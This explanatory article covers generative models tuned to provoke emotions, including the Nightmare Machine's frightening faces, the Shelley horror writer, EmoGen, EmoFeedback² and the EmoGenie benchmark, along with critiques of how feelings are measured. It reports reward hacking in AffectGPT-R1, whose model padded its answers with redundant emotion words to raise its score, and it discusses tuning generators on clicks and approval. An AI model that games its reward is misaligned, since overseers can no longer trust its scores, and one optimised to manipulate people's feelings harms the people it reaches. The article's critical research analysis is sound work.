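# Generative Models Optimized to Provoke Human Emotions

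## How a generator can be tuned to produce a feeling

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large collection of images, text, sound or video and produces new examples of the same kind. Developers mostly tune these models to be realistic or useful, but researchers and companies have sometimes tuned them to provoke feelings, such as fear at a face, sadness at a story or guilt at leaving a conversation. In other cases, the feeling was a by-product of tuning the model to win people's attention or approval.

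Novelists, film directors and advertisers have long worked on people's feelings. A generator mainly adds a new procedure. It can produce a thousand versions of a picture or a sentence, and if some signal identifies the ones that produce the intended feeling, its operators can keep those or train the generator to make more like them. The signal is nearly always a proxy, or stand-in, for the feeling, such as a score from another program or a count of clicks. How well the tuning works depends heavily on how closely the proxy follows what people feel.

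A study that measures only people's feelings does not show whether their behaviour or beliefs changed. A person can feel fear and do nothing about it, click on a headline out of boredom, or change their mind without any strong feeling.

### Expressed, recognized and evoked emotion

In a photograph of a weeping child, the sadness on the child's face is the expressed emotion. A viewer or a program may name the emotion in the picture as sadness, and that is the recognized emotion. The evoked emotion is what the viewer feels, which could be pity, tenderness, alarm or irritation. Music is a familiar example of recognized and evoked emotion differing. In the experiment behind *Sad music induces pleasant emotion*, listeners used 62 words and phrases to rate both the emotion they perceived in each excerpt and the emotion they felt, and the two differed, as the title indicates.

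People also seem to agree less about the emotion an image stirs in them than about the emotion it shows. *EmoGenie* (Xing, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 judgments on each of 6,400 generated images, half meant to express an emotion and half meant to evoke one. Agreement was 0.68 when annotators named the emotion a depicted person showed and 0.45 when they named the emotion they felt, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The comparison is rough because the two halves used different images and different lists of emotions. Still, the emotion an image is said to evoke is an average over people who partly disagree, so a generator can match that average without producing the intended feeling in a given viewer.

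### Naming and measuring a feeling

One way to describe feelings is to sort them into categories. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), Robert Plutchik's has eight, and some lists are much longer. The length depends partly on method. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner began with 34 candidate emotions, gathered 2,185 short videos to induce them, and asked viewers which of the 34 they felt. Cowen and Keltner found a large number of distinct dimensions. Critics replied that the pair's statistical technique tends to recover the categories the researchers put in.

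A feeling can also be placed on continuous scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from relaxed to excited. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activating, so they land close together on these two scales. Some researchers therefore add a third, dominance, for how much in control a person feels. Scales and categories are partly compatible, because a category can be a point or region in the space of scales. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* notes this, but also finds no consensus on the underlying structure. The choice matters when tuning a generator, because a system that pushes valence down and arousal up may produce fear, anger or disgust, and the two scales alone won't show which.

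Measuring a feeling is harder than naming it, and there is no gold standard for doing so, according to *Characterization of the Nencki Affective Picture System by discrete emotional categories*. The most common method is to ask people what they feel. Questionnaires do this after the event, but most cover only broad positive and negative feeling, a limitation that motivated *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire*. Ratings can also track a feeling as it changes. For one dataset in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, participants watched videos they had recorded and rated their emotional experience from 0 to 100 every half second. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that all such reports depend on people's beliefs about themselves and on translation into words, and that some people cannot name what they feel.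 Participants who can guess that a picture is meant to frighten them may also report fear just to be cooperative.

Researchers can instead ask observers to judge what someone else is feeling. This is easier, but it measures agreement among observers, which Barrett and colleagues warn is often mistaken for accuracy.

Bodily signals such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity can be measured without human judgment, but interpreting them requires it. In anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure, or pattern of measures, that reliably identifies one emotion. Outside the laboratory, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, followed 781 students who wore a smartwatch for about three months and answered short surveys four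 times a day. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations. The association between reported sleep quality and the watch's measure of sleep duration was much stronger, at 0.26. Eiko Fried, a member of the team, gives the most likely reason for the weak stress result in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), which is that a faster heartbeat can mean fear, excitement, stress or sexual arousal. Heart rate therefore indicates arousal but not valence. However, the watch's formula is a trade secret, and the students reported little stress and were asked about it with a single question, so a better instrument could probably find a stronger association.

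### The optimization loop

Almost every attempt to tune a generator towards a feeling follows the same cycle.

1. The generator produces several candidates for one request, say a hundred versions of a face.
2. A signal gives each candidate a score.
3. The operators use the scores in one of two ways. They can select, keeping the top candidate and leaving the generator as it was. Or they can train, adjusting the generator's internal parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.
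4. The cycle repeats. Where the signal is one person's measured response, and that response decides what the person meets next, engineers speak of a closed loop.

*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the training version in detail. Its system names the emotions of people in video clips and does not try to provoke emotions, but the same method can be used to train a generator that does. For each clip, the model writes four answers, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. An answer's reward therefore matters only relative to the others in its group. The algorithm then makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable, with a limit on how far one step can go. Many developers also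 penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, but Lian and colleagues dropped that penalty because it reduced performance.

The signal in step 2 can come from an emotion classifier, a program that has learned from human labels to predict which emotion an image, text or face expresses or evokes. It is fast and needs little computation, so it can score millions of candidates. But it reproduces the labellers' mistakes, and the labels often describe the emotion expressed rather than the one evoked. A reward model similarly learns from people's ratings or choices, then scores outputs in their place. Training on such substitutes for human judgment can make a system worse. In one variant of AffectGPT-R1, other AI models judged which answers fitted the clip best, and training on their judgments lowered the system's score from 62.5 to 59.9. Lian and colleagues suspect that current models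 are too poor at judging human preferences to be used this way.

A person's own response is a closer measure of the intended feeling, but it is slow to collect. Someone who has to score a hundred frightening faces will be tired or used to them by the end. Sensors remove the need to ask questions, but a raised heart rate can have more than one cause.

A generator can also be tuned on behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, which a platform can record at almost no cost. But a click can result from anger, curiosity, habit or accident. Even in simpler matters, what people do can differ from what they report. Siepe and colleagues cite earlier work in which questionnaires and behavioural tasks for self-control barely correlated. A company may also care only about clicks, in which case the tuning will produce the feeling only if it happens to increase them.

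### Affective computing and the dispute over faces

Affective computing is work on machines that detect, imitate or influence emotion. The engineer Rosalind Picard coined the term, and her 1997 book *Affective Computing* defined the field as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Much of the work since then has been on detection, especially from faces. A dependable face reader would provide an excellent signal for the loop, since an operator could point a camera at the audience and score its fear directly.

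Researchers dispute whether facial expressions are a reliable measure of emotion. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a scowl means anger, a smile means happiness, and so on. They asked whether people make the expected face when they have the emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures. On reliability, they cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected face appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes, and its intensity correlated at 0.32 with the measure of emotion. There was little evidence on specificity, because most studies didn't count how often the face appeared without the emotion. In two field studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that many psychologists take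 as the sign of real happiness, and contact with an audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did.

Later work has mostly reinforced the disagreement. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the studies again and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The intensity of the emotion and that of the facial expression had a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, accepts the figures but rejects the conclusion, because the link is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology.

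A correlation of 0.30 is reasonable support for the theory that feelings and faces are connected, but it means that the strength of the feeling accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression. That is a weak basis for a program that must judge one viewer from one face. Context makes the judgment harder. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that actors given detailed scenarios posed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and that viewers judged the same faces differently once they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a pair of studies in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

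### What a weak proxy buys

A small calculation shows how much the quality of the signal matters. Give every candidate a felt score F, the average strength of feeling it would produce in viewers, and a proxy score P. Rescale both so that across candidates they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

F = rP + √(1 − r²) · E,

where E is random error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and independent of P. Now pick the candidate with the highest P out of n. Because the choice used only P, the error term still averages zero for the winner. The winner's expected felt score is therefore r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

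| Candidates (n) | Expected maximum | Expected felt score, r = 0.2 | Expected felt score, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 2.27 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, so a better proxy can help more than extra search. Choosing among just four candidates with a proxy at r = 0.7 gives a gain of about 0.72, more than choosing among a thousand with the weak proxy at r = 0.2. The weak proxy is also unreliable from one pick to the next. With a hundred candidates, the selected candidate moves people less than an average one about three times in ten, compared with about once in a hundred at r = 0.7.

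The units are standard deviations across candidates, so if all the candidates provoke similar feelings, even a gain of two makes little difference to what people feel.

Xing and colleagues compared nine AI models' predictions with people's average ratings of generated images. The correlation, r, was between 0.58 and 0.86 for valence (how pleasant an image feels) and between 0.26 and 0.50 for arousal (how stirring it is). An r of 0.7 is therefore realistic for valence but too high for arousal. Both ranges probably overstate the proxy's accuracy. The images covered emotions from contentment to disgust, whereas a hundred versions of one frightening face differ much less, and narrower variation usually lowers the correlation. The ratings were also averaged over 15 people, and one viewer's response is harder to predict.

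### When the score rises and the output gets worse

The calculation also assumes that the correlation among ordinary candidates holds among extreme ones. Optimization tends to make that assumption false, because it selects for whatever raises the proxy, including features unrelated to the goal.

AffectGPT-R1's main reward measured the overlap between the emotion words in the model's answer and those chosen by human annotators. So that synonyms would count as matches, the scoring merged words of similar meaning, using charts that group fine-grained emotions under broad ones. Repeating an emotion in different words therefore did not lower the reward, and each added word was another chance of a match. During training, the model began to answer with long, redundant lists of emotion words, an example of reward hacking.

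Lian and colleagues responded by testing three penalties that shrink the reward whenever the model lists more words than the annotators did. For a clip with three human labels and an answer of six words, the strictest penalty multiplies the reward by 0.25, the middle one by 0.5 and the loosest by about 0.61. All three stopped the padding. The version without a penalty had the highest test score, 68.39, against 68.05, 67.79 and 67.44 from loosest to strictest. These gaps are small for a test of 532 clips and may be noise. But the test used the same measure as the reward, so anyone comparing scores alone would have preferred the model that padded its answers, and the padding was noticed only because someone read them.

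A generator rewarded by a fear classifier could go wrong in the same way, by adding more and more of whatever features the classifier associates with fear, whether or not viewers find the result frightening.

### Five tests of reliability

So a high proxy score is weak evidence that a model has learned to provoke emotions in people. Five kinds of test would provide stronger evidence.

1. **Effect against a control.** People who meet the tuned output should report more of the feeling than similar people who meet a comparison output, ideally with chance deciding who gets which. A common yardstick is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the groups differ by one point on a nine-point scale and ratings have a standard deviation of two, d is 0.5.
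2. **Specificity.** The output should raise the intended emotion and not just arousal or unpleasantness in general, which researchers can check only if they ask about the other emotions too. When Xing and colleagues prompted eight image generators for pictures that would make viewers angry, anger came top of the viewers' votes for between 0% and 38% of the images, depending on the generator. Disgust often took its place.
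3. **Gain from the optimization.** A frightening picture may owe everything to its subject, or to a plain request for something frightening. The right comparison is the same generator with the same request and without the tuning or selection.
4. **Transfer.** A candidate that came first with one group of raters was partly lucky with those raters, and its lead should shrink with new ones. The effect needs to survive new people and new settings, and preferably another culture.
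5. **Effect on belief or action.** This calls for its own measurement, such as a donation, a vote intention or a decision to stay in a conversation, and again for a control group. A study can pass the other four tests and leave this one open. It can also fail them and pass this one, since people sometimes act on a message that left them cold.

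## The Nightmare Machine: generated faces meant to frighten

For Halloween 2016, MIT Media Lab researchers Pinar Yanardag, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan opened a website called the Nightmare Machine. It displayed computer-generated "Haunted Faces" and "Haunted Places" (landmarks such as the Taj Mahal, redrawn in the style of a slaughterhouse or a toxic city), and visitors voted on which pictures were scary. Cebrian told The Tech that it was "just a fun experiment" and that it had drawn more than a million visitors in one week (*New Media Lab algorithm brings Halloween scares to the world of AI*, 2016). In *Scene at MIT*, Rahwan half-jokingly concluded from the first 300,000 votes that "the AI demon is here, and it can terrify us."

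The project's scientific paper, *Nightmare Machine* (Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues, 2021), added a controlled experiment on how the faces affected people's mood, which votes alone could not establish. As far as the team knew, nobody had automated the production of scary images before.

### Making the faces

The team first generated ordinary faces and then made them gruesome. Training a generator directly on scary faces would have been simpler, but no suitable large collection existed.

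The ordinary faces came from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image x and estimates the probability that it came from the training collection and not from G. Both networks are scored on the same quantity,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

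where the first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it. Ideally, the process ends with generated images so similar to the real ones that D can do no better than a coin toss. Yanardag and colleagues used 202,599 photographs of celebrities as the training collection. The resulting faces measured only 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of an icon on a screen.

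The team then applied neural style transfer, a method for redrawing one picture in the manner of another. It starts from an image and changes it step by step to reduce a weighted sum of two distances:

α · (distance from the content picture) + β · (distance from the style picture).

Both distances come from an image-recognition network. The content distance compares which visual patterns the network detects at each place in the picture, so keeping it small preserves the layout of the face. The style distance compares which patterns occur together anywhere in the picture, so reducing it carries over colours and textures. The team used one style picture for all the faces. The New Daily's *Nightmare Machine is being taught how to scare us* (2016) identified it as a picture of a zombie.

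The first procedure optimized for resemblance to photographs of celebrities and the second for resemblance to a picture of a zombie; neither measured fear. The faces were gruesome because the researchers chose that picture. Yanardag told The Tech that the faces were "equally creepy from the AI's point of view", although people found some much scarier than others. Information about which faces frightened people had to come from the votes.

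### A million votes

Visitors saw faces in batches of ten, drawn at random from a pool of 500, and marked each one Scary or Not Scary. In nine months they cast 1,091,345 votes from 147 countries, slightly more than half of them Scary. Each face received roughly 2,200 votes on average, enough to estimate to within about two percentage points the share of voters who called it scary.

To test whether a program could learn what voters responded to, Yanardag and colleagues labelled the 200 faces with the most Scary votes as scary and the 200 with the most Not Scary votes as not scary. They then retrained an existing image-recognition network to tell the two groups apart. The network correctly classified 65% of faces it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing, so the votes depended partly on visible features that it could detect. If scores and votes were roughly normally distributed,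 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the network's score and a face's standing in the vote. The score is therefore a fairly weak proxy, and it predicts votes rather than fear.

The team also tried to predict how individual people would vote, using matrix factorization, a technique common in film and shopping recommendations. It assigns a short list of numbers to each person and each image, and predicts a vote from how well the two lists match. The team coded Scary as +1 and Not Scary as −1, and fitted the model to 199,436 votes from 10,000 people. On another 85,419 votes, its root-mean-square error was 0.93. Guessing 0 every time would score 1.0, because every vote is one unit away from 0, so the model removed only about 13.5% of the squared error. A forecaster who knew only that one outcome of each vote was 68% likely would do about as well. Some of that small gain may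 come from detecting people who call nearly everything or nearly nothing scary, rather than from learning which images frighten a particular person.

Yanardag and colleagues also saw cultural patterns in the votes. When they grouped countries by voting record, the United States appeared next to Canada, Japan next to Korea, and Portugal next to Spain. These pairings are plausible, but the team did not test whether they could have arisen by chance, and the averages for countries with few voters are unreliable.

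### The experiment with 752 people

A visitor who votes Scary may be frightened, or may only recognize that the face looks like a typical horror picture. The team acknowledged this problem and ran a separate experiment to address it. They registered their analysis plan in advance, recruited 752 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one of three sets of ten faces:

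- the generated faces with the most Scary votes
- the generated faces with the fewest Scary votes
- photographs of real people with neutral expressions, from a standard research collection.

Participants then filled in two established questionnaires. One measured anxiety (how calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried they felt). The other measured negative affect (how afraid, nervous, upset, hostile and ashamed they felt) and positive affect (how active, determined, attentive, inspired and alert they felt). The table shows each generated set's effect compared with the neutral photographs, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

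| Measure | Most-voted faces | Least-voted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Negative affect | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Positive affect | −0.21 | no significant difference |

The generated faces clearly unsettled people. With a d of 0.58, a random person from the most-voted group would report more anxiety than a random person from the photograph group about 66% of the time. The raw scores differed by 8.1 points, apparently on the questionnaire's usual scale of 20 to 80. If so, the average answer shifted by about 0.4 points on a four-point question, which is a noticeable change in mood but much milder than terror.

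The least-voted faces did almost as well, and the two generated sets did not differ significantly on any measure. Because these sets were the two extremes of a pool of 500, choosing the most-voted faces over average ones should make even less difference. The observed gaps were 0.10 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.07 for negative affect. With about 250 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of 0.25, but it could have missed a smaller benefit from selection.

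Several things could explain why the votes mattered so little. All the faces shared one zombie style, so their effects may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. People may have voted more on whether a face looked like horror than on what they felt. Or any ten gruesome faces in a row may produce about as much unease as such pictures can. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

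The least-voted faces also affected women's anxiety more than men's, by 6.7 points. The team had planned to look for this difference, but it was the only significant gender difference among several comparisons, so it needs replication.

It is also unclear whether the unease was fear. Only one of the five negative-affect items concerned fear, and the published results combine all five. Neither questionnaire covered disgust, an obvious response to a rotting face. The participants could probably also guess what the researchers expected. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) lists such guessing among the main weaknesses of experiments that induce moods. Here it could have inflated the effect of both generated sets and hidden a real difference between them, since anyone shown ten zombie-like faces would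 make the same guess.

### What the neutral photographs leave out

The photographs were sharp pictures of real people, whereas the generated faces were tiny, often distorted and gruesome. Showing a fourth group the generated faces before style transfer would have separated the unease caused by the zombie style from the unease caused by blurred, slightly wrong features.

Yanardag and colleagues open their paper by asking whether computers can learn to induce emotions "faster and better than humans can", but their experiment did not test this, because no group saw horror made by people, not even the zombie picture used for the style. Research on film gives a rough idea of how strongly human-made material can affect people. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues pooled 45 studies with 6,675 participants and found that unpleasant clips shifted how pleasant or unpleasant people felt by 1.49 standard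 deviations compared with neutral clips. That is more than twice the effect of the Nightmare Machine's faces on negative affect. But films have movement, sound and a story, and the film studies used different designs and scales, so the gap does not show that a human artist would have made scarier still images of faces.

Later studies made closer comparisons using newer image generators. *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* (Gilbert, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched AI-made pictures to standard emotional photographs and found the same pattern of responses but weaker effects for the AI versions. *Beyond traditional stimuli* (Chiu, Sou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-made negative images combined unpleasantness and arousal much as standard picture sets do.

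### Did the votes make the machine scarier?

Several news reports in 2016 described the Nightmare Machine as improving with every vote. According to Engadget's *MIT taught a machine to give you nightmares* (2016), the team fed 200,000 votes back into the algorithm, which then produced scarier images more consistently. Hunt (2016), in *Meet the Nightmare Machine, AI’s discovery of our deepest fears*, wrote that users' rankings allowed the algorithm to improve. The website encouraged this impression. Motherboard quoted it as asking visitors to "Help our algorithm learn!", and Weisberger, in *A.I. 'Nightmare Machine' Knows What Scares You*, reported that its instructions said votes would help the algorithm "learn scariness".

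The researchers' own statements, however, suggest that they did not use the votes to adjust the generator. On the day Engadget's article appeared, The New Daily quoted Cebrian describing feedback as a future step, to follow "once we are able to incorporate close to a million reviews". Yanardag also described scarier and personalized faces as a possibility. The 2021 paper describes a fixed pool of 500 images, all made by the same procedure. The team used the votes to study preferences, train the classifier and choose pictures for the experiment. They listed tailoring the generator to people's preferences as future work.

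There is no good evidence that the votes ever changed the generator. The project scored candidate images and selected some of them once, but it did not produce new faces in response. A generator retrained on the votes might have made faces more frightening than any of the original 500, or it might only have become better at winning votes. The experiment therefore tested selection from a fixed pool, and it provides little evidence of what training on votes could achieve.

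Rahwan's group later built a game in which scores did influence new pictures, but people made the pictures and a machine judged them. In *Spook the Machine* (Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues, 2026), 832 players made 15,719 images during Halloween 2024 to frighten AI characters, each with an assigned phobia such as a fear of losing data. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how strongly each submitted image triggered the character's phobia, and the successful ones went into a public gallery. Scores rose over roughly the first thirty prompts for a character and later declined. Players' prompts became steadily more predictable from earlier ones when only the fright score counted, but not when novelty counted as well.

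The players seem to have drifted towards whatever had already scored well, much as a generator might when trained on a fixed score. But Brinkmann and colleagues had no comparison group that played without a gallery, so they cannot be sure that players were copying one another. They also did not check GPT-4o's ratings against human judgments, so a winning picture might not scare a person.

### Shelley, the horror writer

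In October 2017 Yanardag, Cebrian and Rahwan turned from pictures to text with Shelley, a program named after Mary Shelley, who wrote *Frankenstein*. It used a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what came before. The team trained it on more than 140,000 stories from r/nosleep, a Reddit forum for amateur horror, according to MIT News' *Can artificial intelligence learn to scare us?* Every hour Shelley posted the opening of a story on Twitter. People replied with the next part, Shelley added another, and so on.

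Yanardag told MIT News that a second algorithm learned from the crowd's feedback over time, and predicted that more collaboration would lead to "scarier stories". But the feedback was at best loosely related to fear. Engadget's *AI can write surprisingly scary and creative horror stories* (2017) reported that Shelley continued only the stories with the most likes and retweets. People can like a story because it is frightening or because it is absurd, and the plots the team advertised included a pregnant man waking up in a hospital.

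Verdict counted more than 200 stories written with Twitter users, which is evidence that people enjoyed the game but not that the stories scared them. Testing Yanardag's prediction would require readers to rate early and late stories without knowing which were which, and testing Shelley's skill would require a comparison with stories by people, but the launch publicity included neither the ratings nor the comparison.

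It isn't even clear what makes the human-written stories on r/nosleep frightening. *Decomposing the Fundamentals of Creepy Stories* (2022), an analysis of text from the forum, found that writers of scary stories tend to use humanlike words, and compared this to the unease people feel at almost-human images. It cautioned that such patterns may not be what frightens readers, and that finding out would take a controlled study of their reactions.

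## Image generators given a target emotion

The Nightmare Machine used a hand-picked gruesome style, so it could target only fear. Later systems let a user ask for sadness, or for something pleasant and calm, and the generator determines what to draw.

Before these systems, researchers mostly recoloured or restyled existing pictures, which did little to change their emotional effect. In *EmoGen*, Yang, Feng and Huang (2024) cite a restyling method that reached the intended emotion only 29% of the time. They argue that people respond mainly to what a picture shows, and built a generator that chooses content to suit the emotion.

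### Steering a diffusion model

Like most recent image generators, EmoGen is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise ε to an image and have a network estimate that noise from the noisy image z, the noise level t and a numerical encoding c of the image's caption. Training reduces the average squared error,

E‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of a few dozen steps. The encoding c influences every step, so the same starting noise can become a dog or a house, depending on the caption.

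The easiest way to request an emotion is to name it in the prompt, but "awe" does not name anything to draw. When Yang and colleagues tried three rivals to EmoGen on awe, all three tended to produce dim, densely textured pictures. A developer who wants better control can change the encoding c (as EmoGen does), adjust the parameters θ, or have another model rewrite the prompt.

### EmoGen: from an emotion to things that evoke it

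Yang and colleagues started with EmoSet, a collection of 118,102 images, each labelled with one of eight emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear or sadness. They trained a network to predict the labels and used its internal coordinates as an "emotion space", in which images with the same label lie close together. Each emotion corresponds to a cloud of points with a known centre and spread. When a user requests amusement, the system draws a random point from the amusement cloud, so repeated requests give different pictures.

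A diffusion model needs encodings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar coordinates, so a small network has to translate the point that represents an emotion into CLIP's space. CLIP groups pictures by subject, so a toy, an amusement park and a Christmas tree lie far apart, although all three may amuse people. The network therefore has to map each emotion to many subjects.

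Training the translator on the noise error alone worked badly. That error rewards similarity in colour and texture, so "amusement" came to mean bright colours with no clear subject. The team's remedy was an attribute loss, which pulls the encoding towards the name of the object or scene in each training image, such as "cemetery", and pushes it away from other names. Some objects have no particular emotional effect, though. To find out which, the team ran an emotion classifier over all the images containing a given object and averaged the probability it assigned to each emotion. That average, α, sets the balance between the two goals:

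total loss = (1 − α) · noise error + α · attribute loss.

A cemetery has a high α for sadness, so the system learns to draw cemeteries when asked for sadness. Trees appear in images for every emotion, so the system gives them less weight. In effect, α estimates which objects change people's feelings in a predictable direction, but the estimate comes from a classifier rather than from people's reactions.

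The main score also came from a classifier, which assigned the intended emotion to 76.25% of EmoGen's images, compared with 70.77% for ordinary Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, and 65.75% for EmoGen without the attribute loss. Yang and colleagues warn against relying on this score alone. A generator that answered every request for awe with the same odd picture could still score well, as long as the classifier could tell that picture from those for the other seven emotions.

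In a smaller test with human judges, 14 participants matched EmoGen's images to the intended emotion with 82% accuracy. When they compared sets of images from EmoGen and Stable Diffusion, they said 74% of the time that EmoGen's gave the stronger sense of the emotion. But they did not name the emotions in the rival systems' images, so there is no baseline for the 82% figure. They also chose the emotion that "best describes the image", which a person can do without feeling anything.

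EmoSet's labels are another weak point. According to Mehta and Buntain's *Generating Fearful Images* (2024), EmoSet's compilers searched the web with emotion keywords, asked people to confirm the resulting labels, and kept those that at least seven out of ten accepted. An annotator might accept a label that fits an image even if the image mainly evokes another emotion. Mehta and Buntain give the example of a yawning cat labeled "anger", though many viewers would find it amusing or cute.

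### EmoFeedback²: a model as judge

EmoGen's classifier helped set up the training but wasn't used to evaluate the generated images. *EmoFeedback²* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used a model to evaluate the generator's output and trained the generator on those evaluations. Its targets are two numbers from 1 to 9, one for valence and one for arousal. These allow finer requests than eight categories do, but they can't separate fear from anger.

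The judge is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Shu and colleagues made it by training Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 14,563 images that people had rated for valence and arousal. They rewarded it for naming the right emotion category and for predicting each rating to within half a point. Giving every prediction inside that margin the same reward worked better than scaling the reward to the prediction's accuracy, and cut the average valence error from 0.82 to 0.52. This is probably because people's ratings are too uncertain for a tenth of a point to mean much.

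Training the generator then followed the loop that Lian and colleagues used for AffectGPT-R1. The generator, a version of Stable Diffusion, made eight images for each prompt and target. The judge estimated each image's valence and arousal, and the reward depended on how close these were to the target. Because the judge scored only finished images, its scores couldn't show which denoising steps made a picture gloomy, so the algorithm gave all of a picture's steps the same reward. A penalty kept the generator close to its starting point.

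The written feedback comes later, when someone uses the system, and does not change the parameters. The generator makes eight images, and the system selects the best and worst matches to the target emotion. A vision-language model describes how the two differ, suggests improvements and rewrites the prompt without changing its subject. Three rounds take about 51 seconds on one processor.

The table shows the average distance from the target in points. A separate evaluator model, not the judge that provided the rewards, scored the first four rows. This makes it less likely that the generator merely learned to exploit its judge.

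| System | Who judged | Valence error | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | model | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| With written feedback only | model | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| With reward training only | model | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| With both | model | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| With both | 20 people | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image, the best rival | 20 people | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The 20 people did not know the targets, and their ratings confirmed that the system follows instructions better than its rivals. But they put its advantage over Qwen-Image in arousal at 0.18 points, about half the advantage in the model's ratings on either of two test sets. Shu and colleagues also asked for the same picture at valences of 2, 5 and 8. People saw valence change in the right direction in 87% of neighbouring pairs, and the figure for arousal was 84%. For an untuned version of Stable Diffusion, the figures were 54% and 52%, close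 to the 50% expected by chance.

The human raters did not rate pictures by the original generator, so the effect of the feedback can be measured only from the model's scores. They rated the valence and arousal they perceived in each picture, which may reflect the emotion they recognized rather than one they felt.

Shu and colleagues tried replacing their judge with PickScore, a reward model trained only on which pictures people prefer. Its errors were 0.62 and 0.85, higher than the specialized judge's but lower than the 0.81 and 0.89 of a general vision-language model with no training on emotion. Preference data therefore seems to contain some information about what moves people, which matters for systems that learn from approval.

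### How often generators reach the intended emotion

EmoGenie, a benchmark by Xing and colleagues, tests image generators that were not tuned for emotion. Of its 800 prompts, 400 are meant to evoke an emotion in the viewer, with 50 for each of EmoSet's eight emotions. Most describe a scene, such as "a long dark corridor with no visible end" for fear. Each of eight generators made one picture per prompt, without retries, and 15 people per picture chose the main emotion it made them feel. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the intended emotion received the most votes or tied for first.

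| Generator | Amusement | Anger | Awe | Contentment | Disgust | Excitement | Fear | Sadness | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ (2024) | 42 | 0 | 66 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 70 | 66 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 56 | 8 | 76 | 88 | 54 | 80 | 56 | 54 | 59 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 58 | 2 | 76 | 94 | 68 | 74 | 70 | 54 | 62 |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | 58 | 12 | 80 | 96 | 86 | 84 | 74 | 90 | 73 |
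| Z-Image (2025) | 74 | 16 | 68 | 98 | 80 | 82 | 70 | 78 | 71 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 74 | 38 | 74 | 98 | 84 | 84 | 90 | 76 | 77 |
| Seedream 5.0 (2026) | 48 | 32 | 62 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 92 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-Image-2 (2026) | 52 | 22 | 76 | 100 | 84 | 84 | 90 | 94 | 75 |
| Average | 58 | 16 | 72 | 95 | 78 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 69 |

The generators of 2024 succeeded about 60% of the time, and later ones succeeded 71 to 77% of the time. Success rates rose most for the four negative emotions, with the largest gain for sadness, and did not rise for awe. Each generator's success rate for a single emotion is based on 50 pictures, so a gap of ten points between two generators could easily be due to chance.

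Anger is still the clear failure, with an average of 16%, no better than random voting. One anger prompt was a freshly painted wall sprayed with graffiti, which would infuriate the owner but gives a stranger little reason to care. The same generators drew recognizably angry people 40 to 77% of the time, so the difficulty is making the viewer angry. GPT-Image-2 shows a similar gap across all emotions, with 91% for expressed emotion and 75% for evoked emotion.

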